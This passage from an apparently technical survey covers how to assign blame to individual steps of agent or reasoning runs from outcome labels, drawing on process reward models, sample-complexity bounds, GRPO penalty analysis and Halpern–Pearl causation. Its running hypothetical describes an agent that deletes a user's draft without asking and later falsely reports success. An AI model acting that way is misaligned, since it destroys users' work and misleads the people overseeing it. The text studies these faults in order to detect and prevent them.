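| OlympiadBench | 15.4 | 86.1 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 11.3 | 84.6 | 19.9 | 25.1 |

The new method averaged 40.2 over the four sets, and the best rival averaged 38.1. The lead was larger with a base model of 3 billion parameters, 37.6 to 30.9. The new method also needs less computation than four of the five rivals, which rely on estimates of a step's value made by having a model complete the solution repeatedly from that point and counting the right answers. But the new method missed the first error in most flawed solutions outside the easiest set, and at least one rival did better on the two hardest sets.

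The method also needed some step-level labels. The researchers chose α = 1 by trying twenty values on the MATH problems in ProcessBench, where people had marked the errors. Several competing methods used the same problems to set a threshold. Higher values of α improved scores on the two hardest sets but reduced them on GSM8K. In later experiments with other data, the best values were 0.2 and 0.03, so the best setting may depend on the kind of task.

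Two of these experiments compared the method with training on step-level labels. In the first, the researchers took solutions in which people had marked the first error and kept only whether each solution contained one. A model trained on these whole-solution labels scored 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to a model trained on the marked steps. In the second, which covered fourteen subjects including law and chemistry, the model trained on whole-solution labels scored 46.0 and the model trained on step-level labels scored 49.5. Both models performed unevenly in the second experiment and wrongly flagged errors in about two-thirds of the sound solutions.

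The verdicts in both comparisons were unusually accurate because they came from labels on the steps themselves. A check of the final answer would have accepted any flawed solution that happened to end correctly. The experiments show that a verdict on the whole solution can replace most of the information in step-level labels if it depends on whether any step is wrong, but they don't show that verdicts this accurate are easy to obtain.

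### Faults that take two steps

Some faults require a combination of steps. Suppose a reviewer rejects a run only if the agent misreads a file's date and later deletes that file. Some accepted runs will contain a misread date without a deletion, and others will contain a deletion based on a correct date. Under the standard assumption, these accepted runs show that both steps are acceptable, so no step is left to explain the rejection. A solver like the one used for robot paths would report that no solution exists. A trained model would more likely assign some of the blame to each step, as the Rescorla–Wagner rule did when a fault required two features.

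Foulds and Frank describe several alternatives. In the presence-based version, a bag gets its label only if it contains an item of every required kind. A photograph shows a beach if it contains both sand and water, because sand alone could be a desert and water alone could be an ocean. The threshold-based version requires a minimum number of each kind, and the count-based version can also set a maximum. In the collective version, every item contributes equally to the label, but a weighted form lets some contribute more.

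These versions can express more kinds of fault, but someone has to choose among them in advance, and the more general ones allow more explanations of the same labels. They also ignore the order of the steps, even though misreading a date, for example, matters only if it happens before the deletion.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, gave the learner a memory, so that the value of a step could depend on what had happened before it. In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a flat area and scores points in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key. The learner sees the agent's positions and the total score for each trajectory, and must work out what each step was worth.

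A model without memory, which valued each position separately, predicted the totals badly, with a mean squared error of 7.76. Three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. The one that predicted totals best was poor at valuing individual steps. Its average error on steps was 0.010, close to the 0.011 of the model without memory, though it varied widely between repeats. A model that had to assign a value to every step during training had an error of 0.001. These results illustrate Sabato and Tishby's warning that good predictions about bags need not give good labels for items. The scores came from a program, and Early and colleagues left tests with human judges to future work.

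Prefixes represent combinations more simply. The first seven steps of the disk-space run include both the misread date and the deletion, so a model can classify the prefix ending at step 7 as bad and the one ending at step 4 as acceptable. The blame then falls on the step that completes the combination. But Jia and colleagues count any false conclusion as an error, so by their definition the run has already gone wrong at step 4, before the agent has done any harm.

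### Repaired errors and lucky answers

An agent may also correct its own mistake. If the agent had managed to restore the draft, the reviewer might have accepted the run. The standard assumption would then imply that every step, including the deletion, was acceptable. Using prefixes doesn't help, because a prefix that contains an error stays bad however the run continues.

Jia and colleagues outline a way to extend their method to reasoning that corrects itself. The extension represents a solution as a network of conclusions, each linked to the ones it depends on, and removes any conclusion that the model has withdrawn. The process reward model then scores only what remains, so a solution that went bad can become good again. This makes sense for mathematics, where a withdrawn claim need not affect the answer. But if a model deletes a user's draft and then successfully repairs the damage,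 a reviewer may still want to forbid the deletion, since the user could have lost the draft.

The opposite problem arises when a flawed solution reaches the right answer and the checker accepts it. In exact elimination, one such mistake can permanently rule out the true explanation. Trained models are less sensitive to these mistakes. When Jia and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the sound solutions in a training set with flawed ones labeled "correct", the ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0.

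That result is encouraging for mistakes scattered among many kinds of error. Repeatedly accepting the same fault is likely to do more damage, because it gives the learner consistent evidence that the fault is acceptable. If reviewers check only how much disk space the agent freed, for example, they will accept most of the runs in which it deletes old files without asking, and the learner will infer that it need not ask.

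## When do outcome labels fail to reveal the fault?

Even accurate verdicts on whole runs may give too little information about individual steps. Two theoretical results differ on how serious this problem is because they concern different kinds of task and different goals. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from one result per run takes only moderately more data than learning from a mark on every step. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, proves that the number of results needed to judge an early step grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow it.

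### When outcomes are enough

In the setting of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, every step earns a reward that the learner cannot see, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner has a fixed collection of runs, each with its total. It finds the step rewards that best reproduce the totals, then treats them as if someone had marked the steps. With probability 1 − δ, its error in predicting the average total of a new policy is at most a constant times

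H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of runs, and M is the number of candidate sets of step rewards. C measures coverage, or how well the data represent what the new policy will do. If the new policy takes some action in some situation ten times as often as the agent that produced the data, C is at least 10. If the data never contain that action in that situation, C is infinite.

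Covering single actions is much easier than covering whole runs. Suppose an agent chose between two options at each of twelve steps by flipping a coin, and its choices did not affect the situation at later steps. A new policy that always takes the first option takes it twice as often as the agent did at every step, so C is 2. But the policy's full run appears on average only once in every 4,096 runs of the data. Many earlier analyses required the data to cover whole runs, while the new theorem requires it to cover only single actions.

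Errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel within a run, but comparing runs can expose them when many runs reach the same situation by different routes and continue from it in different ways. Suppose the learner overestimates one route by 0.3 and underestimates one continuation by 0.3. The total for that combination is right, but other runs join the same route to other continuations, and their totals will be wrong unless the learner also underestimates those continuations by about 0.3. All the totals can be right only if the error is nearly the same on every route into the situation, with an opposite error on every continuation. Those errors also cancel when a new policy combines the routes and continuations in new ways, so the estimate of its total reward cannot be far off if it stays in well-covered situations.

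The guarantee covers the value of policies and does not ensure that a learner identifies the faulty step. A learner might score every action at step 4 too low by 0.2 and every action at step 7 too high by 0.2. The errors would cancel, so all its totals would be right and it would rank policies correctly.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much more data a learner needs when it sees only the total reward for each run. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs a number of runs that grows as H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps in a run, compared with H³/ε² when it sees every step's reward. For runs of a hundred steps, that is roughly a hundred times as much data. Their worst case has a single situation at each step and only two actions, so the need for extra data comes entirely from compressing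 many rewards into one number. With preference pairs, the data needed grows with run length at the same rate, apart from constants.

### When every step has to be right

A sum of step scores describes many tasks poorly, since one false step can invalidate a whole proof. Emadi gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step independently has a 99% chance of being correct. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. Training that rewards the number of correct steps would give nearly the maximum reward to a policy that fails in almost two-thirds of its runs.

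Emadi looked for such cases among 50 solutions that a language model wrote for GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In eight of them, an automatic check rated at least 80% of the steps correct although the final answer was wrong. But in six of those eight, the check rated no step wrong, because it tested the arithmetic and missed mistakes in setting up the problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the gaps in that check than of the effect of adding up scores.

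If a run succeeds only when every step does, the favourable result for sums no longer holds. Ren and Xie prove that a learner may then need about 2^H runs, even when C is at most 2. Suppose, for example, that a combination lock has twelve steps, and one of two actions is right at each. A random attempt has a 1 in 4,096 chance of opening it, and a failed attempt reveals almost nothing about which actions were right. Marking each step of a single attempt right or wrong would reveal the whole combination. By their bound, the learner needs at least 1,024 runs to bring its expected shortfall below 1/8, and about 3 × 10²⁹ if there are a hundred steps.

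Outcome labels are nearly useless for locating the fault when the agent almost never succeeds. Multiple-instance learning also assumes that a run is rejected if any step is bad, so an accepted run shows that all its steps were good. This assumption caused less trouble in the earlier examples because accepted runs were common. If each of twelve steps has an independent 5% chance of being bad, reviewers accept 54% of runs.

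An exponential gap can also arise in short tasks. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that choose which runs to try. They found that outcomes are nearly as informative as step rewards, within a factor of about H, in tasks where one set of data could cover every policy reasonably well. But they also constructed a two-step task whose rewards depend on d features. A learner that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one that sees only their sum needs a number exponential in d. This is because the step rewards have a simple structure that the learner can exploit without good coverage, but that structure is hidden when the rewards are added together.

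### How later steps hide an early fault

Emadi compares two hypotheses, that step t was sound and that it was faulty, and calculates how differently the outcomes would turn out. Later steps tend to blur the difference. An agent that misreads a file's date may still ask before deleting the file, and an agent that reads the date correctly may go wrong later. Let Δ² be the strength of the signal just after step t, meaning how easily data from that point would distinguish the hypotheses. (Emadi uses a statistical measure called χ²-divergence.) If at most a fraction η of the signal survives each later step, then after d more steps

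remaining signal ≤ η^d × Δ²

For example, suppose a run is either sound or flawed and has a 4% chance of switching between the two at each step. Any difference in the probability of being flawed shrinks to 92% of its size with each step. The signal depends on the square of this difference, so η is 0.92², or about 0.85.

A learner needs roughly 1/(η^d × Δ²) outcomes to tell the hypotheses apart. With Δ² = 0.2, this comes to:

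| Steps between the fault and the outcome | Outcomes needed, η = 0.85 | Outcomes needed, η = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 130 | 41 |
| 50 | 17,000 | 970 |
| 100 | 57 million | 190,000 |

The critical horizon is the greatest distance at which n outcomes could still reveal the fault. Setting n × η^d × Δ² equal to 1 and solving for d gives

d = ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

With 10,000 outcomes and Δ² = 0.2, the numerator is ln 2,000 = 7.60. If η = 0.85, the denominator is 0.163 and the horizon is about 47 steps. If η = 0.90, the denominator is 0.105 and the horizon is about 72 steps. In a 50-step process, the earliest steps are therefore out of reach when η = 0.85 but may be within reach when η = 0.90. In the example of sound and flawed runs, raising η from 0.85 to 0.90 corresponds to cutting the chance of switching from 4% to about 2.6%.

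The formula gives an upper limit, so a fault inside the horizon may still go undetected. Emadi simulated a process with η = 0.7 and 1,000 outcomes for each hypothesis. The predicted horizon was 26 steps, but a simple test did no better than chance at about 23 steps.

In other simulations the signal faded exactly as predicted, but Emadi had built those chains so that the bound would hold with equality. These simulations confirm the mathematics but do not show how fast the signal fades in real language models. Emadi's tests on GSM8K did not measure the fading either. Some indirect evidence comes from Kazemnejad and colleagues, who had found that models trained to predict success from unfinished solutions give nearly the same prediction for all early steps. Emadi argues that this is the best possible prediction when outcomes carry almost no information about those steps, but a failure of training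 could produce the same pattern.

The fading signal matters for agents that take a hundred steps, but it is hardly an obstacle in the disk-space run. Step 4 of that run is eight steps from the end, so with η = 0.85 and Δ² = 0.2, about 18 outcomes might be enough.

### Where the assumptions differ

Emadi attributes the disagreement to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with length when any step may ruin the run. But the learner also has different evidence in the two proofs. Emadi's bound applies to tests that use only the final outcomes, while the learner in the equivalence theorem also uses the intermediate states. If a learner can recognise a flawed state, it can use neighbouring steps to estimate the 4% chance of switching. It can then calculate the effect of an early fault by multiplying along the chain, without detecting that effect in the outcomes.

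Learners and reviewers also have different goals. If roughly half of all runs succeed, a fault at the edge of the 47-step horizon changes the success rate by only about half a percentage point, which is also the typical sampling error in 10,000 outcomes. Ignoring such a fault barely lowers a learner's average result, but a reviewer may still want to forbid it. For example, deleting a draft would hardly affect the success rate if the agent could usually restore the file later, but the user might not want the agent to take the risk.

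The favourable theorem is hard to apply to language models. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that if the situation includes all the text so far, as it usually does in analyses of these models, covering situations amounts to covering whole runs. Two runs that differ early never reach the same situation again, so routes and continuations cannot recombine. An engineer could group texts by meaning so that runs meet again, but grouping also causes the blurring in Emadi's analysis, and coarser groups blur more.

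A model can still learn about steps from outcome labels when the two are closely linked. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict on a solution. If the verdicts are accurate and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, the written reasoning must contain information about which steps are correct. When the link is looser, the model can give accurate verdicts without that information.

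### More attempts or more checkpoints

One response to a weak signal is to let the agent attempt each task many times. This helps only slowly, because doubling the number of independent outcomes extends the critical horizon by 4.3 steps if η = 0.85 and by 6.6 if η = 0.90. Attempts at one task also tend to repeat the same mistakes. If their outcomes have correlation ρ, then W attempts are worth only

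W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, ten attempts are worth 3.6 and five hundred are worth 5. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49, and sixteen attempts were worth about two. This limit applies to conclusions drawn across many tasks. If an engineer restarts the agent from one exact state and samples each continuation independently, further attempts do keep improving the estimate for that state.

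Checkpoints help much more. A checkpoint is a verdict on the state of a run before it ends, so the signal from a fault has to last only until the next checkpoint. In the 50-step process with η = 0.85, one checkpoint at the midpoint cuts the longest a signal must last from 50 steps to 25, and the number of runs needed from about 17,000 to about 290. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, equal spacing is best, because the hardest fault to detect is at the start of the longest gap. In a 20-step simulation, three equally spaced checkpoints gave a worst-case error of 0.41, while random schedules and those crowded towards one end gave between 0.69 and 0.77.

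If the signal fades faster in some places, the checkpoints there should be closer together. Emadi's method puts each checkpoint as far after the previous one as the signal allows. This uses the fewest checkpoints possible, but to keep the amount of data manageable, their number must still grow almost in proportion to the length of the process.

In the disk-space run, two equally spaced checkpoints would come after steps 4 and 8. If the user's files are intact at the first checkpoint and damaged at the second, the damage occurred during steps 5 to 8. The failed restoration and the false report both came later, so neither can explain it.

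The benefit of checkpoints also depends on the kind of feedback they provide. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al., 2025) divides runs into m equal segments and compares two kinds. When the learner receives a noisy total for each segment, extra segments hardly help. When it receives only "good" or "bad", its losses while learning contain the factor exp(H × r/2m), where H is the number of steps in a run and r is the largest possible reward for a step. With twelve steps and r = 1, this factor is about 403 for a single verdict and about 7 for three. When a total is very high or very low, the verdict is almost always the same, so it reveals little about the exact total. Shorter segments have less extreme totals, and their verdicts vary more with what happened. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026)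 extends these results to tasks with too many situations to list. It also lets the learner choose where to divide each run, and its guarantee is strongest for equal segments.

### Features that never occur apart

More data can eventually reveal a weak signal, but it doesn't help when there is no signal. If agents try to restore a file whenever they have deleted one without asking, and at no other time, the deletion and the attempted restoration are confounded. Each new run is equally probable whichever action is at fault, so even after a million runs the learner favours whichever explanation it favoured at the start.

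In this case, the signal in Emadi's formula is zero and the required number of outcomes is infinite. Ren and Xie use a coefficient, κ, that compares the difference between two sets of step rewards with the difference between the outcomes they predict. κ also becomes infinite when different step rewards always predict the same outcomes.

The assumption of good coverage can hide this problem. A learner that blames the attempt to restore will keep deleting files and stop trying to recover them. Every run in the data that contains a deletion also contains an attempt to restore, so C is infinite for this policy and the equivalence theorem guarantees nothing about it. If one run in a thousand contained a deletion without a restore attempt, 10,000 runs would include about ten useful examples.

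Marking the faulty step would distinguish the deletion from the attempt to restore, because they happen at different steps, but it would not show which feature is at fault when several occur together in one step.

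## What does a model learn when every step of a failed attempt is penalized?

Engineers usually train language models on results alone. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one of the most widely used methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and a checker scores each one. Training then makes every token more likely in attempts that score above the group's average, and every token less likely in attempts that score below it. An older method, PPO, needs a second model, called a critic, to predict how well an attempt should go. Using the group's average instead saves a lot of computing.

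If attempt i receives the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

and every token in the attempt gets this same advantage.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to free disk space. A reviewer accepts one, which scores 1, and rejects three, which score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The accepted attempt therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 on every token, and each rejected attempt gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain a step gives a rough idea of what happens to it:

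| Step | Attempts that contain it | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the folders | All four | 0 |
| Looking for a backup first | Two rejected | −1.15 |
| Deleting the draft without asking | Three rejected | −1.73 |
| Misreading a file's date | The accepted one and one rejected | +1.15 |

Training neither encourages nor discourages listing the folders, although it occurred in three failures. Looking for a backup was sensible, but training discourages it two-thirds as strongly as it discourages the deletion, because the accepted attempt happened not to include it. Training even encourages misreading dates, because the accepted attempt included a misreading that did no harm.

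More generally, if a fraction p of all attempts succeed, and a fraction q of the attempts containing a certain step succeed, the step's average advantage is (q − p)/√(p(1 − p)). Its sign depends only on whether the step is more common in successes or in failures, whether or not the step affects the outcome.

The size of the penalty also depends on the rest of the group. If seven of eight attempts succeed, every token of the lone failure gets −2.65, but if only one succeeds, every token of each failure gets −0.38. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the faults they share. Some versions of the method, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep only groups with at least one success and one failure.

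*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. A model correctly works out that 5 × 4 = 20, but then writes 20 + 3 = 24. The penalty for the wrong answer also applies to the correct 20. A second attempt also reaches 20 and goes on to the right answer, 23, so its reward cancels the penalty on that shared step. If the second attempt had reached 23 by another route, the correct 20 would have become less likely.

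This example simplifies patterns in their training runs and is not a transcript. Jiang and colleagues also compared the reward's effect on each token with a teacher's effect. The teacher was a copy of the model that was given the correct solution. The two effects conflicted at 37% to 46% of token positions, depending on the model and dataset. But the teacher can be wrong, and the conflicts also occurred in successful attempts, so these figures don't show how many sound steps were penalized.

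### Useful searches in failed attempts

A more direct estimate comes from search agents, which answer a question by writing a query, reading the results and searching again. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, had agents make five attempts at each question, with up to four searches per attempt and three documents per search. Nobody had marked the individual searches, so the researchers pooled the documents that successful attempts at the same question had retrieved. They counted a penalized search as likely correct if all of its documents were in this pool. For Qwen2.5-7B, 43.97% of the penalized intermediate steps met this test. The share was higher for early searches because more steps followed them that could go wrong.

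Finding the same documents as a successful attempt doesn't prove that a search was useful. The researchers therefore asked another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge 100 searches at each level of overlap. It rated 83% of them helpful when all three documents were in the pool, 59% when two were, 39% when one was and 17% when none were. The researchers also checked 100 searches with full overlap themselves and judged 89% helpful. The overlap test therefore counts some unhelpful searches as helpful and misses some helpful ones. If DeepSeek's percentages also hold for penalized searches, at least 46% of those were helpful, so the original estimate may be slightly low.

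The test misses useful documents that only failed attempts found, like the backup in the disk-space example. It also identifies no useful searches when every attempt in a group fails, as happened in 25% to 30% of groups for most of training. When it does identify a useful search, a successful attempt has retrieved the same documents, so a similar search may have received a reward that offsets the penalty. The 43.97% therefore measures how often penalties fall on steps that were probably useful, but not how much harm those penalties do.

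To find out, Wu and colleagues trained the agents again, multiplying each search's penalty by the share of its documents that were missing from the pool. In an attempt with an advantage of −0.58, a search with two of its three documents in the pool gets −0.19, and one with all three gets no penalty. Searches that largely repeat an earlier one still get the full penalty, so that an agent can't avoid penalties by repeating a good query.

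Their full method, CalibAdv, also addresses search agents' tendency to collapse during training. The agents' writing first turns into a jumble of letters and symbols, then into one repeated word. With standard GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 58 of 205. Negative advantages had outweighed positive ones for almost the whole run. Wu and colleagues suggest that, because failed attempts are mostly well-formed sentences, penalizing them drove the model away from coherent language, and that there was too little reward to counteract this. They therefore scaled up the positive advantages on the final answer to match the negative ones.

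They also stopped training the model to produce the marker that opens each turn, and put it in the prompt instead. This marker appears in every attempt, so its rewards and penalties should cancel, as they did for listing the folders. In practice the marker's probability fluctuated widely, which suggests that rewards and penalties cancel less reliably than the simple sums imply.

The changes had these effects on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over seven question sets. F1 here measures how well the words in the agent's answer match those in the correct answer.

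| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, last saved version before the collapse | 49.15 |
| With the marker in the prompt | 52.63 |
| With reduced penalties on useful searches as well | 56.25 |
| With balanced advantages on the final answer as well | 56.70 |

The full method also raised the score from 49.64 to 52.26 on a smaller Qwen model and from 44.75 to 51.34 on a Llama model. The average relative gain across the three models was 11.8%.

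Reducing the penalties on useful searches added 3.6 points. When the researchers instead halved every penalty on intermediate steps and kept the rest of the method, the score was 55.1, only 1.6 points lower than when they chose which steps to spare. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from smaller penalties in general.

The evidence that imbalance causes collapse is fairly good, because the researchers varied the balance directly. On the smaller Qwen model, training collapsed when the positive advantages were too small, and was stable but less successful when they were too large. But imbalance may not be the only cause, since moving the marker was enough for Qwen2.5-7B to complete training, although about 7% of its outputs were still close to nonsense.

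### Blame for trying again

Some sound steps are systematically more common in failed attempts. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. If the code produces an error, the agent usually tries again, so attempts with code errors contain more code. When the final answer is wrong, GRPO penalizes the original error and every retry equally, even if a retry fixed the code and a later mistake caused the wrong answer.

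For example, suppose two attempts succeed and two fail, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. Each success contains 20 tokens of code, and each failure contains 60 because of retries. The advantages summed over all code tokens are 2 × 20 − 2 × 60 = −80. The study uses a version of GRPO that calculates its averages over turns instead of attempts, and the researchers prove that in this version the total is negative exactly when failures contain more code per turn than successes.

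When Qwen2.5-3B was trained this way, the total was negative in 80.8% of 500 batches, mainly because longer attempts counted for more. In 73.6% of the batches, the total would have been positive if every attempt had carried the same weight.

The agent's performance also declined. Its accuracy on test problems peaked at 39.0% at step 200 and fell to 26.6% by step 500, below the 35% reached in a comparison without tools. The share of its code that ran successfully averaged 69% over the first 200 steps and 48% over the remaining 300. The agent kept using tools despite the penalties, and its average number of calls in failed attempts rose from 1.13 to 2.03. Poor code leads to retries, which bring more penalties, so the decline may have contributed to the imbalance as well as resulted from it.

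The researchers' remedy has three parts. If the average advantage of the code tokens in a group is negative, they raise every code token's advantage by the same amount to bring the average to zero. They also compare the scores of attempts with and without tools, and keep training the model on code from earlier successes. Average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 39.9% to 43.5% for one with 3 billion. Without the first part, the smaller model's accuracy was 3.0 points lower, which suggests that the imbalance matters. This correction doesn't identify the fault, because it raises the advantage of a broken call and a successful retry by the same amount.

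### What a model can learn from failures alone

A step can have a negative total and still become more likely, because it competes with the other steps the agent could have taken at that point. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent has just deleted the user's draft. In 50 of them it tries to restore the file, and reviewers reject 40. In the other 50 it does nothing, and reviewers reject them all. Training that only penalizes rejected runs applies 40 penalties to trying to restore the file and 50 to doing nothing. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other, and on balance the agent becomes more likely to try to restore the file.

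Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested training of this kind. They had models make eight attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems, then trained one version only on the successes and another only on the failures. They measured how often each version solved a problem on the first try, and how often at least one of 256 tries was right. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were:

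| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

The model that learned only from failures did almost as well as GRPO on the first try, although nobody had rewarded a correct solution or marked an error. It also did better over 256 tries, because it kept more of its variety. Training on successes alone made the model repeat the solutions it had already found. (AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 50.0 and 53.3 is a single problem.)

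Zhu and colleagues also explain why penalizing whole attempts does so little damage to the sound parts. The update that lowers each token's probability contains the factor 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gave that token. This factor is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50%, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. Grammar and routine calculations therefore change little, because their probabilities are already nearly 100%. A correct but unusual step has much less protection, because the model gave it a lower probability. The probability that a penalized token loses goes mostly to the alternatives that were already likely.

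Other research supports learning from failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Math Reasoning*, found that a method using both right and wrong answers consistently outperformed training on right answers alone. *Harnessing Negative Signals* reports good results from using a teacher model's wrong solutions, which engineers usually throw away.

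The success of failure-only training seems to conflict with the search agents' collapse when penalties outweighed rewards, but the tasks differed. Zhu and colleagues trained strong mathematics models to write a single solution, and they conclude that penalties refine what a model already knows without teaching it new behaviour. The search agents worked over several turns, with retrieved documents added to the text each time. Rewards still helped in mathematics, where the best overall results came from keeping the successes at a tenth of their usual weight. This raised the first-try score on MATH to 76.6%.

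Uniform penalties average out best when a model often tries different continuations from the same point, so that its sound steps appear in successes as well as failures. This happens more easily in a short mathematics problem than in a long task. Agents' runs soon diverge, and only one run in a group of eight may reach a particular error. If that run fails, its retry after the error is penalized, and no other run in the group offsets the penalty. Because the model uses the same parameters in every situation, the penalty can also affect how it behaves after other errors. More attempts can correct blame that falls on a step by chance, but they help less if failed attempts tend to be longer and length gives an attempt more weight. Methods that mark the first error can spare the sound steps before it, if someone can identify that error.

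## What makes a step the one at fault?

Lawyers often decide whether an act caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the act. A step in a failed run meets this but-for test if the run would have succeeded had that step been different. The result depends on what the agent does instead and on what happens afterwards.

Suppose the agent asks about the draft at step 7 of the disk-space run, and the user tells it to keep the file. The draft survives. If the agent instead only skips the deletion, it still believes the file is old and may delete it later. The table shows what happens to the draft under three assumptions about the rest of the run.

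| Change to the run | Recorded steps follow | Agent continues alone | Later steps are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: reads the date correctly | Lost | Probably survives | Survives |
| Step 7: asks, and the user refuses | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Step 7: skips the deletion | Survives | May be lost later | Survives |
| Step 9: restores from a copy, if one exists | Survives | Survives | Survives |
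| Step 12: reports the loss honestly | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Researchers identify the step at fault in different ways. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a model reviews a failed run and selects one step and one replacement action. The researchers reset the environment to its exact state before that step, carry out the replacement, and let the original agent continue alone. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a paper on search agents, the test is whether a correct outcome would be attainable "under competent continuation".

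Language models also choose partly at random, so the same correction can work in one replay and fail in the next. *ReplayRCA* therefore scores a replacement by the fraction of replays that succeed. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success, but luck can then make a harmless step look responsible. If 10% of reruns would succeed without any correction, five reruns have a 41% chance of producing at least one success. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent choose the step again and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Rerunning from an early step also lets the agent redo every later step, so this method needs a further rule to identify which step changed the outcome.

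### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The but-for test can fail when a run contains two errors that could each have ruined it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more flexible definition of an actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified that definition.

The definition needs a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations. Each equation determines one variable from others or from background conditions. A small model of the disk-space run might have these:

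- M is 1 if the agent misreads the date, which depends on background conditions such as the date's format.
- D is 1 if the agent deletes the draft without asking. It does so if it has misread the date, so D = M.
- T is 1 if the agent tries to restore the draft, which it does after deleting it, so T = D.
- L is 1 if the draft is lost. In this version of the run there is no copy to restore from, so L = D.

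To work out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with the new value and solves the others again. Under Halpern's modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **Both happened.** X had the value x, and the outcome occurred.
- **The outcome depends on X.** There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept their actual values. If W is empty, this is the but-for test.
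- **Nothing in X is superfluous.** X can stand for several variables at once, but no smaller group of them may meet the other conditions. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also be a cause.

Setting M or D to 0 saves the draft, so the misreading and the deletion are both causes of its loss. Setting T to 0 doesn't save it, no matter which other variables are held fixed, so the attempt to restore it is not a cause. Labels alone could not separate the attempt from the deletion when the two always occurred together. The causal model separates them because its equations describe what each action does to the file, but someone who knows how files work has to supply those equations.

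### When either error would have been enough

Suppose in another run the agent deletes the draft at step 7 and the user's photo album at step 8, both without asking, and the reviewer rejects any run that destroys the user's work. If only one deletion is corrected, the reviewer still rejects the run, so neither deletion is a but-for cause of the rejection. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Under the modified definition, the two deletions together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under earlier versions, each deletion was a cause in its own right, because those versions also allowed situations that had not occurred, such as one in which the album was safe.

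Halpern's example is a forest fire after a lightning strike and a dropped match. If either alone would have started the fire, the two form one joint cause. If the fire needed both, each is a separate cause. This difference matters to an engineer because correcting one error prevents the failure only if the failure needed both.

The deletion caused the rejection of the disk-space run, and the false report at step 12 did not, even for a reviewer who rejects false reports as well as lost work. The report would have been true if the agent had kept the draft, whereas an honest report would not have saved the draft. The reviewer may still want to forbid false reports.

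A later error can also pre-empt an earlier one. For example, at step 4 the agent adds the draft to a list of files that a script will delete at step 10. At step 7 it deletes the draft directly, for an unrelated reason, so at step 10 the script finds nothing to delete. The but-for test again finds no single cause, because if either step were corrected, the other would still destroy the draft. Halpern's definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the script did not delete the draft. The draft would then have survived if the agent had not deleted it at step 7, so the direct deletion is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes the listing at step 4 a cause. In the standard version of this case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first.

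Adding a user's draft to a deletion list is still bad practice, although it did no harm this time. Halpern distinguishes actual causes from general causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A prohibition is general too, so the cause of one failure is evidence about what to forbid but isn't enough to decide it.

### Responsibility and blame

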